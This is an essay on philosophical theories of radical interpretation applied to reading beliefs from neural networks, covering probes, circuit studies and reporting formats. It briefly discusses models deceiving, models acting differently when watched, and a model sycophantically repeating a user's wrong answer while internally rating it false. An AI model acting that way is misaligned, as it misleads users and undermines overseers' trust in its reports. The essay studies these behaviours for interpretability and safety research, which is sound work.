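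In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to work out which local phrase means "is the same as". Someone who prefers "rabbit part" can translate that phrase as "belongs with" and keep all the speakers' answers true. Cases like this support Quine's view that no fact makes one translation correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this view applies to beliefs as well as meanings.

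Donald Davidson worked on a related problem. If someone says "gavagai" when a hare runs past, the word may mean "rabbit" and the speaker may be mistaken, or it may mean "rabbit or hare" and the speaker may be right. A linguist has to work out the meaning and the belief together, because each depends on the other. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that speakers are mostly right and reasonable. Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, quotes Davidson's aim of finding the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Charity alone would favour "rabbit or hare", which makes the speaker right, so Davidson has to balance it against a preference for simple rules of meaning.

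### Lewis's problem of Karl

Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including what he would do in other circumstances, but nothing about his mind. The problem is to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and wasn't proposing a method for real investigators. But people who study a neural network are unusually close to the position he imagined, because they can look up every weight and activation and rerun the system on any input.

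Lewis proposed six constraints on a solution:

| Principle | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Charity | Karl believes and wants roughly what we would, given his evidence and training |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He tries to say "There's a lion" only when there is one, and expects the same of others |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
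| Manifestation | He is normally disposed to say what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive |
| Triangle | His attitudes are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

This version of charity allows for understandable mistakes. If Karl's evidence was misleading, we should attribute to him the errors we would have made in his place.

Lewis also disagreed with Davidson's choice to start with the sentences that a speaker holds true. He preferred to start with everything Karl does and everything that has happened to him, work out Karl's attitudes from that, and interpret his language afterwards. Lewis's first step is hard to apply to a chatbot, since nearly all its behaviour is language. It is easier to apply to agents that edit files and run programs. The exception in the Manifestation principle is also awkward for safety researchers, who often want to find out whether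 a model has a reason to deceive.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis later conceded that he had stated the problem too individualistically, because Karl is not the only being of his kind. It is unclear which networks would count as the same kind. Copies trained from different random seeds are an obvious candidate, but they sometimes learn different rules from the same data.

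### The permutation argument

Lewis spelled out the Rationalization principle with decision theory. An agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Suppose the person with the umbrella assigns a value of 10 to staying dry and −1 to carrying the umbrella, and thinks the chance of staying dry is 0.9 with it and 0.3 without it. Taking it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and leaving it has 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the person takes it.

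We can also replace "I stay dry" with "the number of stars is even" in both attitudes. On this interpretation, the person thinks that if they take the umbrella, there is a 0.9 chance that the number of stars is even, and if they don't, the chance is 0.3. They also badly want the number to be even. The expected utilities are still 8 and 3, so taking the umbrella is just as rational as before, even though the beliefs are absurd.

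It doesn't help to require that the person's beliefs fit together. Describe each situation by the act *a*, whether the person stays dry (*d*) and whether the number of stars is even (*e*). Let *P* be the person's credences and *U* the values they place on situations. The permuted interpretation swaps the last two facts everywhere:

*P*′(*a*, *d*, *e*) = *P*(*a*, *e*, *d*) and *U*′(*a*, *d*, *e*) = *U*(*a*, *e*, *d*)

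The new credences are the old ones in a different order, so they still obey the laws of probability. The expected utility of each act is a sum of the same terms in a different order, so it doesn't change. Any other rearrangement that doesn't change the acts also works.

Some rival readings are less absurd and therefore harder to dismiss. A theorem of Ethan Bolker's about Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory impressed both Lewis and Davidson. It lets an interpreter derive an agent's credences and values from the agent's preferences, if those preferences meet certain conditions. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue that each existing theory of this kind leaves more than one interpretation, doesn't apply to ordinary agents, or needs information that the interpreter can't have.

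The first problem is easy to reproduce. In Jeffrey's theory, agents rank propositions by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. Here are two interpretations of someone thinking about tomorrow's weather:

| Weather | Credence, first reading | Value, first reading | Credence, second reading | Value, second reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Cloud | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
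| Storm | 0.2 | −2 | 0.1 | −4 |

On the first reading, "sun or cloud" has a value of (0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0)/0.8 = 0.5. On the second, its value is (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0)/0.9 = 0.44. Both values lie between those of sun and cloud, and every other combination also falls in the same order on both readings. But on the first reading the person thinks sun and cloud are equally likely, while on the second they think sun is likelier than cloud, and storms are half as likely and twice as bad as on the first.

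Bets could separate the two, because someone who would rather win a dollar if it is sunny than if it is cloudy presumably thinks sun is more likely. But the interpreter would have to know that the person understood the bet. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson say that Davidson rejected Frank Ramsey's earlier gamble-based method for this reason.

### Williams's answer and Chalmers's criticism

The person who connects umbrellas with the number of stars acts rationally but has no evidence for the connection. They have seen rain soak people without umbrellas, but nothing that links umbrellas to the stars. In *Reply to Critics*, the philosopher Robbie Williams (2021) rejects such interpretations because they attribute beliefs that the agent's evidence doesn't support. (He is not the Williams who wrote about language models and colour words.) In his view, the correct interpretation makes the agent as rational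 as possible given both their evidence and their dispositions to act. He means substantive rationality, which includes learning sensibly from experience and looking for good explanations. Good explanations use natural properties, so Williams also has a reason to reject many other bizarre contents.

The interpreter then has to know what the evidence is. Williams identifies it using teleosemantics, the theory that a perceptual state represents whatever it has the function of being caused by.

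But perception and action have a limited range, say 100 metres. An interpretation could be normal within that range and scrambled beyond it, so that the thought that two things are one metre apart would mean that they are one metre apart if nearby or two metres apart if far away. Williams relies on substantive rationality to exclude this interpretation too.

Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, considers this excessive. If perception already represents things as one metre apart, a thought can take on that content. A person can then think about something 200 metres away by putting many such distances end to end, and the thought has a definite content even though its object is outside the bubble. Chalmers also doubts that morality or learning from experience helps determine what anyone thinks. An entirely amoral agent is easy to imagine, and one who refuses to learn from the past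 is only slightly harder. It is much harder to imagine someone who rejects the simplest logical steps or systematically acts against their own ends.

Williams replies that even if we know what a whole perceptual state represents, we may not know what its parts represent. Suppose there are three objects, and only *a* and *b* are one metre apart. If we replace *a* with *b*, *b* with *c* and *c* with *a*, and call two replacements "a schmetre apart" when the originals are one metre apart, then only *b* and *c* are a schmetre apart. If we define the relation this way in every situation, some pair is a schmetre apart exactly when some pair is one metre apart. A part of perception whose function is to respond to one kind of event therefore has the function of responding to the other. The scrambled distance relation raises a similar problem. It agrees with the ordinary one throughout the bubble,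 and Williams points out that the bubble could include the surroundings of all the person's ancestors. He accepts that a better theory of perception might solve this, but nobody has yet supplied the details.

Chalmers's proposal has less perceptual content to start from when a network is trained only on text. The nearest thing such a network has to perception is its input, and a state caused by tokens is most securely interpreted as being about tokens. To assign content about anything else, the proposal would have to rely mostly on substantive rationality, which a network may not have.

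Williams wants his account to cover octopuses, aliens and future AI as well as people, but to exclude Blockhead, an imaginary machine that behaves like a person by looking up every response in an enormous table. If behaviour alone determined beliefs, Blockhead would share the person's beliefs. Williams therefore requires interpretations to fit a system's internal structure. A system might think in something like sentences or maps, but Blockhead is excluded because it does neither.

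### Four standards for a belief

Practical considerations also favour examining a model's internal states. An investigator can pay a person to report credences honestly. Suppose someone who states a credence of *x* in a proposition gets 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. A person whose real credence is 0.7 then expects 79 cents from saying 0.7 and only 75 cents from saying 0.9. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, observe that a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. They propose searching the model's internal states instead, and calling a state belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards.

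Accuracy means that the state should usually mark true sentences as true. It applies only to questions that people know the answer to and that the model ought to get right, given its training. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, which would be closer to Lewis's version of charity. They chose truth because it is easier to check and because true beliefs better explain why a model succeeds.

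Coherence requires the beliefs read from a network to be roughly consistent, and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. The method of reading the network's state must also work for combinations of sentences, such as two sentences joined by "and". A researcher can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

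Uniformity means that the same method should read the state on every topic. A representation of truth would not be uniform if its direction reversed between statements about cities and statements about numbers.

The last standard, use, requires the model to use the state as a belief when generating text.

| Standard | Would exclude | Might let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | A state that separates long sentences from short ones | "Commonly believed" |
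| Coherence | A state that separates "the cup is to the right of the dog" from "the dog is to the left of the cup" | "True in this story" |
| Uniformity | A direction that marks truths about cities but not about numbers | "Likely to be in a textbook" |
| Use | Information that has no effect on the output | A policy of treating *p* as true |

The standards work better together. For example, "true in this story" may be coherent, but it fails on accuracy wherever the story departs from the facts.

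Use is the hardest criterion to test. If a researcher changes the model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". But changing a belief has no single expected effect on the output. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with accurate beliefs, but they use them to give opposite answers. Testing for a belief therefore requires an assumption about the model's goals.

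The evidence on whether models meet these standards is mixed. Early truth probes failed on accuracy and coherence when tested on sentences containing "not", though some later probes pass. Herrmann and Levinstein took the different truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences as weak evidence against uniformity. Bürger and colleagues weakened that evidence by finding a general truth direction for both kinds of sentence. A reading method that has to look in different places could also still be uniform if it followed a rule for where to look. Probes for combined sentences work better at later layers, perhaps because the model evaluates each part first. Steering along truth directions provides some evidence of use, but only on a narrow range of tasks. Friedman and Duede, who reviewed this work in May 2026, found no consensus on whether language models have beliefs.

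### Belief and acceptance

A more basic objection, from Friedman and Duede, is that acceptance without belief could meet all four standards. A lawyer who accepts a client's innocence for the length of a trial has an assumption that guides action, fits with other assumptions and may well be true. A probe trained on true and false sentences cannot distinguish such an assumption from a belief.

Changing the evidence and the stakes separately might distinguish them:

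| Change | If the state is a belief | If it is an acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New evidence against *p*, same stakes | It should weaken | It may stay the same |
| Higher stakes, same evidence | It should stay the same | It may weaken |

Behaviour alone would be a poor guide to the second row. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 that a mushroom is edible, and assigns a utility of 1 to eating it if it is edible and −5 to being poisoned. The expected utility of eating it is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so they eat it. If being poisoned has a utility of −100 instead, the expected utility is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, and they refuse, though their credence is still 0.9. Someone who had merely accepted that the mushroom was edible, and dropped that acceptance when the stakes rose, would also refuse. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher would need to measure the state while varying the stakes, which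 is possible in a network. The researcher would also need a control in which the prompt mentions the same danger in connection with something else, in case the probe responds to alarming words.

Even a clear result might be open to dispute. Friedman and Duede mention the view that beliefs come in fragments, with different fragments active in different contexts. If that view is right, a belief can vary with context too.

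Friedman and Duede propose starting with behaviour. Researchers would treat a language model as a participant in conversations and vary its training, its standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available to it and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. Only then would they look for the mechanisms behind the behaviour. Friedman and Duede borrow this argument from neuroscience. Some fish navigate using weak electric fields. To study how these fish process signals, researchers applied electricity to the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, they realized that such broad signals resemble communication from other fish, while prey produces narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

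This is good advice about where to begin, but behaviour alone can't settle which reading is correct. A model may act differently when it detects that someone is watching, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge. The permutation argument also applies to any record of behaviour, however varied the contexts.

### Four signals on the same answers

If a model has one belief about an answer, different ways of measuring its confidence should roughly agree. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested this in October 2026 on small open models. Each model answered a factual question, received a follow-up message from the user and answered again. Tran compared four signals before and after the message:

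- the confidence that the model stated;
- the likelihood that it gave to the words of its answer;
- the output of a linear probe, trained to predict from the first answers' activations whether they were correct and then left unchanged;
- the probability that the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true.

These are the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions:

| User's message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | "True" |
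| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Says the answer is right | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Says it is wrong and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Says it is wrong and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

The disagreement appears on individual questions as well as in the averages. In a pilot run in which the user simply asked again, likelihood rose while stated confidence did not on 172 of the 200 questions, and on 51 of them stated confidence fell. Likelihood and stated confidence can't both be good measures of one underlying confidence on those questions.

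The probe's output also rose when the model repeated a wrong answer, by an average of 0.32 on questions not used to train the probe. Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps rather than the truth. The result counts against reading the probe as a detector of truth, but less against reading it as a detector of belief, because someone who repeats a mistake may become surer of it. "Persistence" isn't a perfect label either, since the output rose even more when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one.

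The study is also relevant to the chatbot that switched its answer to Sydney. When the user called Qwen2.5-7B's answer wrong and gave a wrong answer instead, the model abandoned 30 correct answers. On those questions, the probability it assigned to "true" for the answer it gave fell by about 0.85. The model was repeating the user's answer while rating it as probably false, which fits acceptance, or a wish to please, better than a new belief. But this probability also fell by 0.17 on questions the model got wrong both before and after the user's challenge, so part of the drop may be a reaction to being contradicted.

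These results are correlations, and most of the analysis was exploratory. On unseen questions, the rise on repeated errors held up in only two of the six models tested, Qwen2.5-7B and, less strongly, Llama-3-8B. Only Qwen2.5-7B showed the fall in stated confidence, although the signals disagreed in other models too. Tran makes no claim about what any model believes, and the results don't show that the models believe nothing, since a single belief could affect four signals that also respond to politeness, repetition or conversation length. The results do show that researchers who report a model's "confidence" need to specify which signal they measured and have some reason for connecting it with belief.

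### Charity towards a network

Davidson held that we could make no sense of someone whose beliefs were mostly false, and that interpretation therefore requires charity. McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objects that if interpreting people meant finding them mostly right, traditional sceptical worries, such as whether there is an external world, would not arise. McGinn proposes working out what a person perceives before assigning beliefs and meanings. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add that charity depends on the interpreter. Three people with different beliefs and desires, all trying to be charitable, would interpret the same person in three different ways.

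The assumption that some set of beliefs and desires will fit is harder to defend for a network than for a person. Lewis's principles come from the common-sense theory of persons, and he thought this theory included the well-confirmed claim that nearly everyone has a system of beliefs and desires that more or less fits it. We have no comparable evidence about networks. If no assignment of attitudes fits a network well, it may have no beliefs in this sense.

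Charity's assumption that a system is somewhat consistent seems indispensable, since it is hard to say what a system believes if it affirms and denies the same thing at random. But researchers should drop the assumption that the system loves the good, at least in safety research, because it presupposes what they are trying to establish. Chalmers's point about amoral agents suggests that they can interpret a system without this assumption.

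It is reasonable to assume that a model's beliefs are true where training corrected its mistakes. A model that often placed Paris in Japan would predict text badly, so training pushed it away from such errors. There is much less reason to make this assumption where human raters rewarded agreement or couldn't check the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly recommend that researchers first establish a method on beliefs that are probably true, then extend it to look for systematic errors. Each extension tests the prediction that the method will still work. This prediction is most likely to fail on subjects that the training data rarely settled, which for many models probably include the model's own situation, such as whether anyone is testing it.

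## When several readings pass every test

Several readings of a state may pass all these tests. Nobody can count them in a large language model, because nobody can list every candidate, but counting is possible in a very small network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on yes/no tasks and tested as many explanations of each network as they could enumerate. They nearly always found more than one that passed, and often thousands.

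### A network with 45,543 interpretations

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which means it outputs "yes" only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It has two layers of three neurons each between the inputs and the output. A single layer can't compute XOR, so the network has to compute intermediate results. For instance, it might compute whether at least one input is on and whether at least one is off, then output "yes" if both are true.

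One search started from the parts of the network. The team tested every possible circuit, meaning a subset of the neurons and connections, by deleting everything outside it. They kept the 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, a yes/no function such as "and" or "or", by dividing its activations into a lower range for "no" and a higher range for "yes". An interpretation was valid if each neuron's value followed from the values of the neurons that fed into it. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

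The other search started from the algorithm. The team wrote down two algorithms for XOR and used interchange interventions to look for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. There are 56 XOR algorithms of a suitable size, so testing the other 54 might have produced more matches.

Choosing a gate for a neuron amounts to choosing a proposition for its state. Imagine a simpler network in which the neuron *u* counts the inputs that are on, *v* counts the inputs that are off, and the output is "yes" when *u* = *v*. Here are two ways to interpret the neurons:

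| Inputs on | *u* | *v* | Output | First: *u* = "at least one is on" | First: *v* = "at least one is off" | Second: *u* = "both are on" | Second: *v* = "both are off" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2 | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| One | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Both | 2 | 0 | no | yes | no | yes | no |

On the first interpretation, the network's answer is "yes" when both propositions are true, and on the second, when both are false. Both interpretations account for every output, but they differ on whether *u* = 1 means "yes" or "no".

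Interventions would rule out both interpretations. Suppose one input is on, so *u* = *v* = 1. Raising *u* to 2 changes the answer to "no", although the first interpretation predicts that it will stay "yes". Lowering *u* to 0 also gives "no", although the second predicts "yes". The interpretation that fits both results is "*u* counts the inputs that are on", which nobody would find by trying only yes/no propositions. So a tie can mean that the right interpretation is missing from the list. But that can't explain every tie, because the search that started from algorithms used interventions and still found several perfect matches.

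The totals include some readings that are not rivals. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network can hold the same information twice, and then both placements are right. The totals also leave out some readings, because the search for gates never assigned one gate to a group of neurons.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. Preferring smaller circuits didn't single out one explanation either, and they reasonably ask whether one extra neuron justifies rejecting an entirely different explanation.

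By contrast, training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, which fell as the team went from one task to four and then levelled off. This offers some hope for language models, which have to use the same neurons for many tasks.

### Many circuits in language models

Researchers can enumerate every explanation of a small group of neurons, though not of a whole language model. Yavuz (2026), *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one that goes from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. The model then often gave the answer to the first step, such as "France" instead of "Paris".

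Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons in three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. Replacing all 12 activations made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, and the smallest subset that had this effect contained between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each had the effect on their own. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for being less sure after seeing some of the results.

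The claim "these four neurons carry 'France'" is often too specific, because four others would pass the same test. But the two subsets need not mean different things. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so any subset with a large enough total effect could change the answer. A better reading might be that the whole group carries the information, with each neuron contributing a little.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can affect a model's output without carrying the content one would expect. Setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The preference depended on these neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried "Paris"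 rather than "Stockholm".

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied whole circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The team varied only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits with an automatic method that tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

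The circuits looked different even when they were extracted from equally common words. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits extracted from the same kind of word. Yet the circuits did about as well on one another's test data as on their own. Connections found with only one kind of word improved accuracy on other kinds 81–97% as much as on that kind. The team also copied the model's internal state from a sequence of rare words into one of common words, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time.

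To check that their method could detect a real difference, they also trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The circuits for the two rules shared few connections, and adding the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

So the 75 circuits seem to be different selections from one mechanism with spare connections, but they aren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, while circuits found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones.

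### The dispute over interchangeable circuits

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-2 small. The task was to choose the right name in sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. Mahale varied seven choices a competent analyst has to make, such as what to put in place of a deleted connection, and used only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act.

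The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next most common (28%) to late layers. Much of the disagreement was due to circuit size, but when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still differed. These statements are about where a computation happens, not what a state means. But a full reading has to identify a part of the network, so analysts who disagree about the part can't be giving the same full reading.

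If the circuits were interchangeable, Mahale argues, they would get the same examples right. To test this, Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two circuits are each right on 90% of examples, and their errors are unrelated. They are both right on 81% of examples and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is 0 if their observed agreement is also 82%, and 1 if they agree on every example.

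| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | The words in the task | The method of analysis |
| Typical overlap in connections | 37–79% | 4% |
| Agreement on examples | 78–93% in the four larger models | 60% |
| Kappa | Near 0 for the same kind of words, 0.15–0.27 for different kinds | 0.015 |
| Conclusion | Interchangeable | Not interchangeable |

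The low kappa doesn't settle the dispute, because Bayat Makou and colleagues also found low values and take them to mean that each extraction introduces its own errors. Two circuits could use the same mechanism but fail on different examples because each is missing a few useful connections. Kappa depends on the errors, so it would then be low even if the circuits usually succeed in the same way.

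The two studies also differ in the circuits they compare. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of that size were right about half the time. A circuit that hardly does the task isn't an equally good explanation of how the model does it. Mahale's largest circuits were about 95% accurate, and all of them led to the same statement, though their kappa was still low.

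Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore have better evidence about whether successful circuits share a mechanism, and Mahale has better evidence about whether two analysts would report the same thing. Both could be right. One could test this by running the Pythia team's transfer tests on only Mahale's accurate circuits. Until someone does, it is safer to rely on what many extractions have in common than on the details of one circuit.

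### Whether there is a fact to find

Two readings may tie because one is correct and nobody has found the evidence for it. Researchers have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible tests on any language model, and new tests do sometimes break ties. "Black" and "mine" seemed equally good readings of a network trained on Othello until someone looked at both players' turns. For large models, it is sensible to assume by default that a tie reflects missing evidence.

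The claim that one reading is correct is harder to defend for the XOR network. Researchers can look up every weight and try every input, whereas the shopper's purchase was hidden in a bag. If one of the remaining readings is correct, something other than the present network must make it correct. Training history could do this for some networks, but here training rewarded only the final answer, regardless of the intermediate steps. Lewis might appeal to natural properties, but "at least one is on" and "both are on" seem about equally natural.

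Quine would say that no fact decides between these readings, even once all the evidence is in, and the XOR network comes unusually close to that situation. But the enumeration shows only that current tests don't decide between them, so it doesn't prove him right. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify leaving any part out. They also point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

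In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) takes a less sceptical view. He treats beliefs as patterns in what a system does, and counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item. Someone who attributes beliefs to a chess player can predict moves without tracking every nerve cell, so on this view the beliefs are real. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, and remarks that critics attacked the comparison, some because they thought centres of gravity were obviously useful fictions and others because they thought them obviously real.

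The same data can contain more than one such pattern. Suppose one interpreter says a chatbot wants to please its users, and another says it wants to be accurate but is easily persuaded. Each description predicts 90% of the chatbot's answers and treats the rest as noise, but they differ on which answers are noise. On Dennett's view, both patterns are real, and no deeper fact makes one of them the chatbot's true desire.

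This explains how a reading can be useful and true to the data without being the only correct one. One objection is that data can be divided into pattern and noise in endlessly many ways, so the view may count too many patterns as real. Dennett thought it very improbable that two interpretations would do equally well on a system's whole history. That is plausible for a person, whose behaviour is rich enough to rule out most alternatives, but not for a network with two inputs.

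Dennett's view doesn't depend on Quine's, although Dennett often linked them. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* criticizes the link because it gives Dennett unnecessary opponents. Someone can reject Quine's thesis about translation and still accept that thoughts are sometimes indeterminate.

Some readings that seem to compete may also describe the same belief. *Patterns, noise, and Beliefs* (2019) develops Dennett's analogy into the view that a report of a belief describes it without specifying its exact content. On this view, several propositions can describe the same belief, but some mislead in some contexts. Suppose the chest is the only antique in the room. "The model believes the key is in the chest" and "the model believes the key is in the antique" might both describe its belief, but the second would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the model could recognize antiques.

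### Quasi-belief and the interpreter's choices

Chalmers says that a system quasi-believes *p* if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes *p*. This definition doesn't require the system to have a mind, so researchers can ask, for example, whether a coding model quasi-believes that it is writing for Linux, which would affect the code it writes.

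If two appropriate schemes give different results, either the system has both quasi-beliefs or the definition needs a rule for which scheme counts. The definition is also based on behaviour, so applying it alone leaves out the evidence from inside the network.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that we must eventually decide whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual one. We could say that ELIZA, an early chatbot that followed simple scripts, quasi-desired to know more about its users, but the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like one of degree. Congdon is right that terms like "quasi-belief" can hide an important difference, but researchers can study much of that difference without deciding what counts as an actual belief. For instance, they can check whether one internal state affects answers on many subjects.

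The same problem arises for Chalmers's thought logs. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* presents a dilemma for interpretivists, who hold that a system's attitudes are those the best interpretation assigns to it. If several interpretations are equally good, the contents of a log depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand, and the log is only a useful tool relative to that interpreter. To avoid this, interpretivists must either defend constraints strict enough to leave a single interpretation or give up interpretivism.

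Accepting interpreter-relative logs does less harm when readers can convert one log into another. For example, 20 °C and 68 °F are the same temperature, and two logs that differed only in such a choice of scale would be equally informative. But "the model believes the key is in the chest" and "the model is supposing that the key is in the chest" predict different answers outside the story. If a log depends on which of these the interpreter chooses, its readers could make different predictions about the same network.

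The interchange test is already strict by the field's standards, yet several algorithms can pass it even in a tiny network. If alignment maps are unrestricted, any algorithm can pass it under the conditions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem. Requiring rationality alone doesn't narrow the choice much either, given the permutation argument.

### Fixing content by relations

A state's content may depend on how it relates to the network's other states, which would constrain how it can be read. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) tested a version of this idea on networks that recognize handwritten digits, with ten output neurons, one for each digit. Lässig shuffled these neurons and tried to identify each one's digit from its incoming weights alone.

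For each pair of output neurons, Lässig calculated how similar their weights were, which gave a 10 × 10 table. Lässig made a reference table by averaging over five networks whose neurons were already labelled, then tried all 3,628,800 orders of the shuffled neurons and chose the one that best matched the reference. This identified every neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, a method that randomly switches off neurons during training. In networks trained without dropout, it identified 38% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, although both kinds of network recognized digits about equally well.

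The method needs enough neurons with different relations. With only two neurons, accuracy was no better than chance, because the first is as similar to the second as the second is to the first. The XOR network has the same problem with its inputs. Swapping their labels doesn't change the task, so the relations required by the task don't determine which input is which.

One might object that the reference networks are an external key, like the rules for decoding an image file. Lässig replies that the method discovers existing structure and works across networks with different architectures. That seems right, but only up to a point. The pattern of similarities is a fact about the networks, and it excludes most ways of assigning the ten digits to the ten neurons.

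But the labels still come from outside the network. If someone relabelled the "3" neuron in every reference network as "a shape people usually call 3", the method would work just as well and recover the new label. Lässig acknowledges that the result depends on context, including the type of data and the question asked. Relations can greatly reduce the number of possible readings, but they cannot distinguish between readings that preserve all the same relations.

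### What a researcher may assert

A cautious researcher can assert only what all the surviving readings have in common. If a state might carry "the key is in the chest and the door is locked" or "the key is in the chest and the lamp is lit", both readings imply that the key is in the chest. If the state might be either a belief or a supposition that the key is in the chest, the researcher can say that the model represents the key as being in the chest, without saying which.

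Reporting only what the readings share is the safest choice if the list of rival readings is complete, but the shared part may be too weak to use. For example, the readings may agree only that a state relates to war, while someone monitoring the model for dangerous goals needs to know whether the state represents a goal of starting a war or just information about one. The shared part can also shrink when someone proposes another reading.

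Alternatively, a researcher can report the rival readings. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict* describes a format for this, which marks a claim as "underdetermined". The report has to state each rival and what it predicts, list the evidence for each, explain why that evidence doesn't distinguish between them, and describe at least one experiment that would. Even a claim with strong causal support can be marked this way if it still has a rival.

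One example is a circuit that helps a model fill in the documentation for a piece of Python code. The circuit might track which variable name belongs to which argument, or it might copy whatever appears at a fixed distance. The results of existing interventions fit both accounts. Putting the names in a different order from the arguments would distinguish the accounts, because they would then predict different outputs.

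A report like this keeps information that the cautious one leaves out, and gives other researchers a next step. But it can include only the rivals that someone has thought of, and a list of 45,543 rivals is too long to read. The format also requires an experiment that may not exist. If the rivals turn out to be equivalent, Mechanistic Validity recommends merging them into one claim. Merging works when the rivals are two ways of writing the same thing, but not if Quine is right and they really conflict.

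Mahale proposes also reporting the share of defensible analyses that lead to the most common statement. A regulator might require at least 80%, and the GPT-2 result reached only 41%. Reporting the share makes disagreement visible without requiring the regulator to choose a method. But calculating it takes many analyses, and it isn't the probability that the statement is true, since analyses that use similar methods can make the same mistake.

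The third option is to assert one reading for a stated purpose. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. An engineer who wants to change the model's answer about France can use any group of neurons that reliably changes it. This gives people a definite statement to act on, but a reading that works for steering may fail as evidence of what the model believes. Readings chosen for different purposes also can't simply go into the same log.

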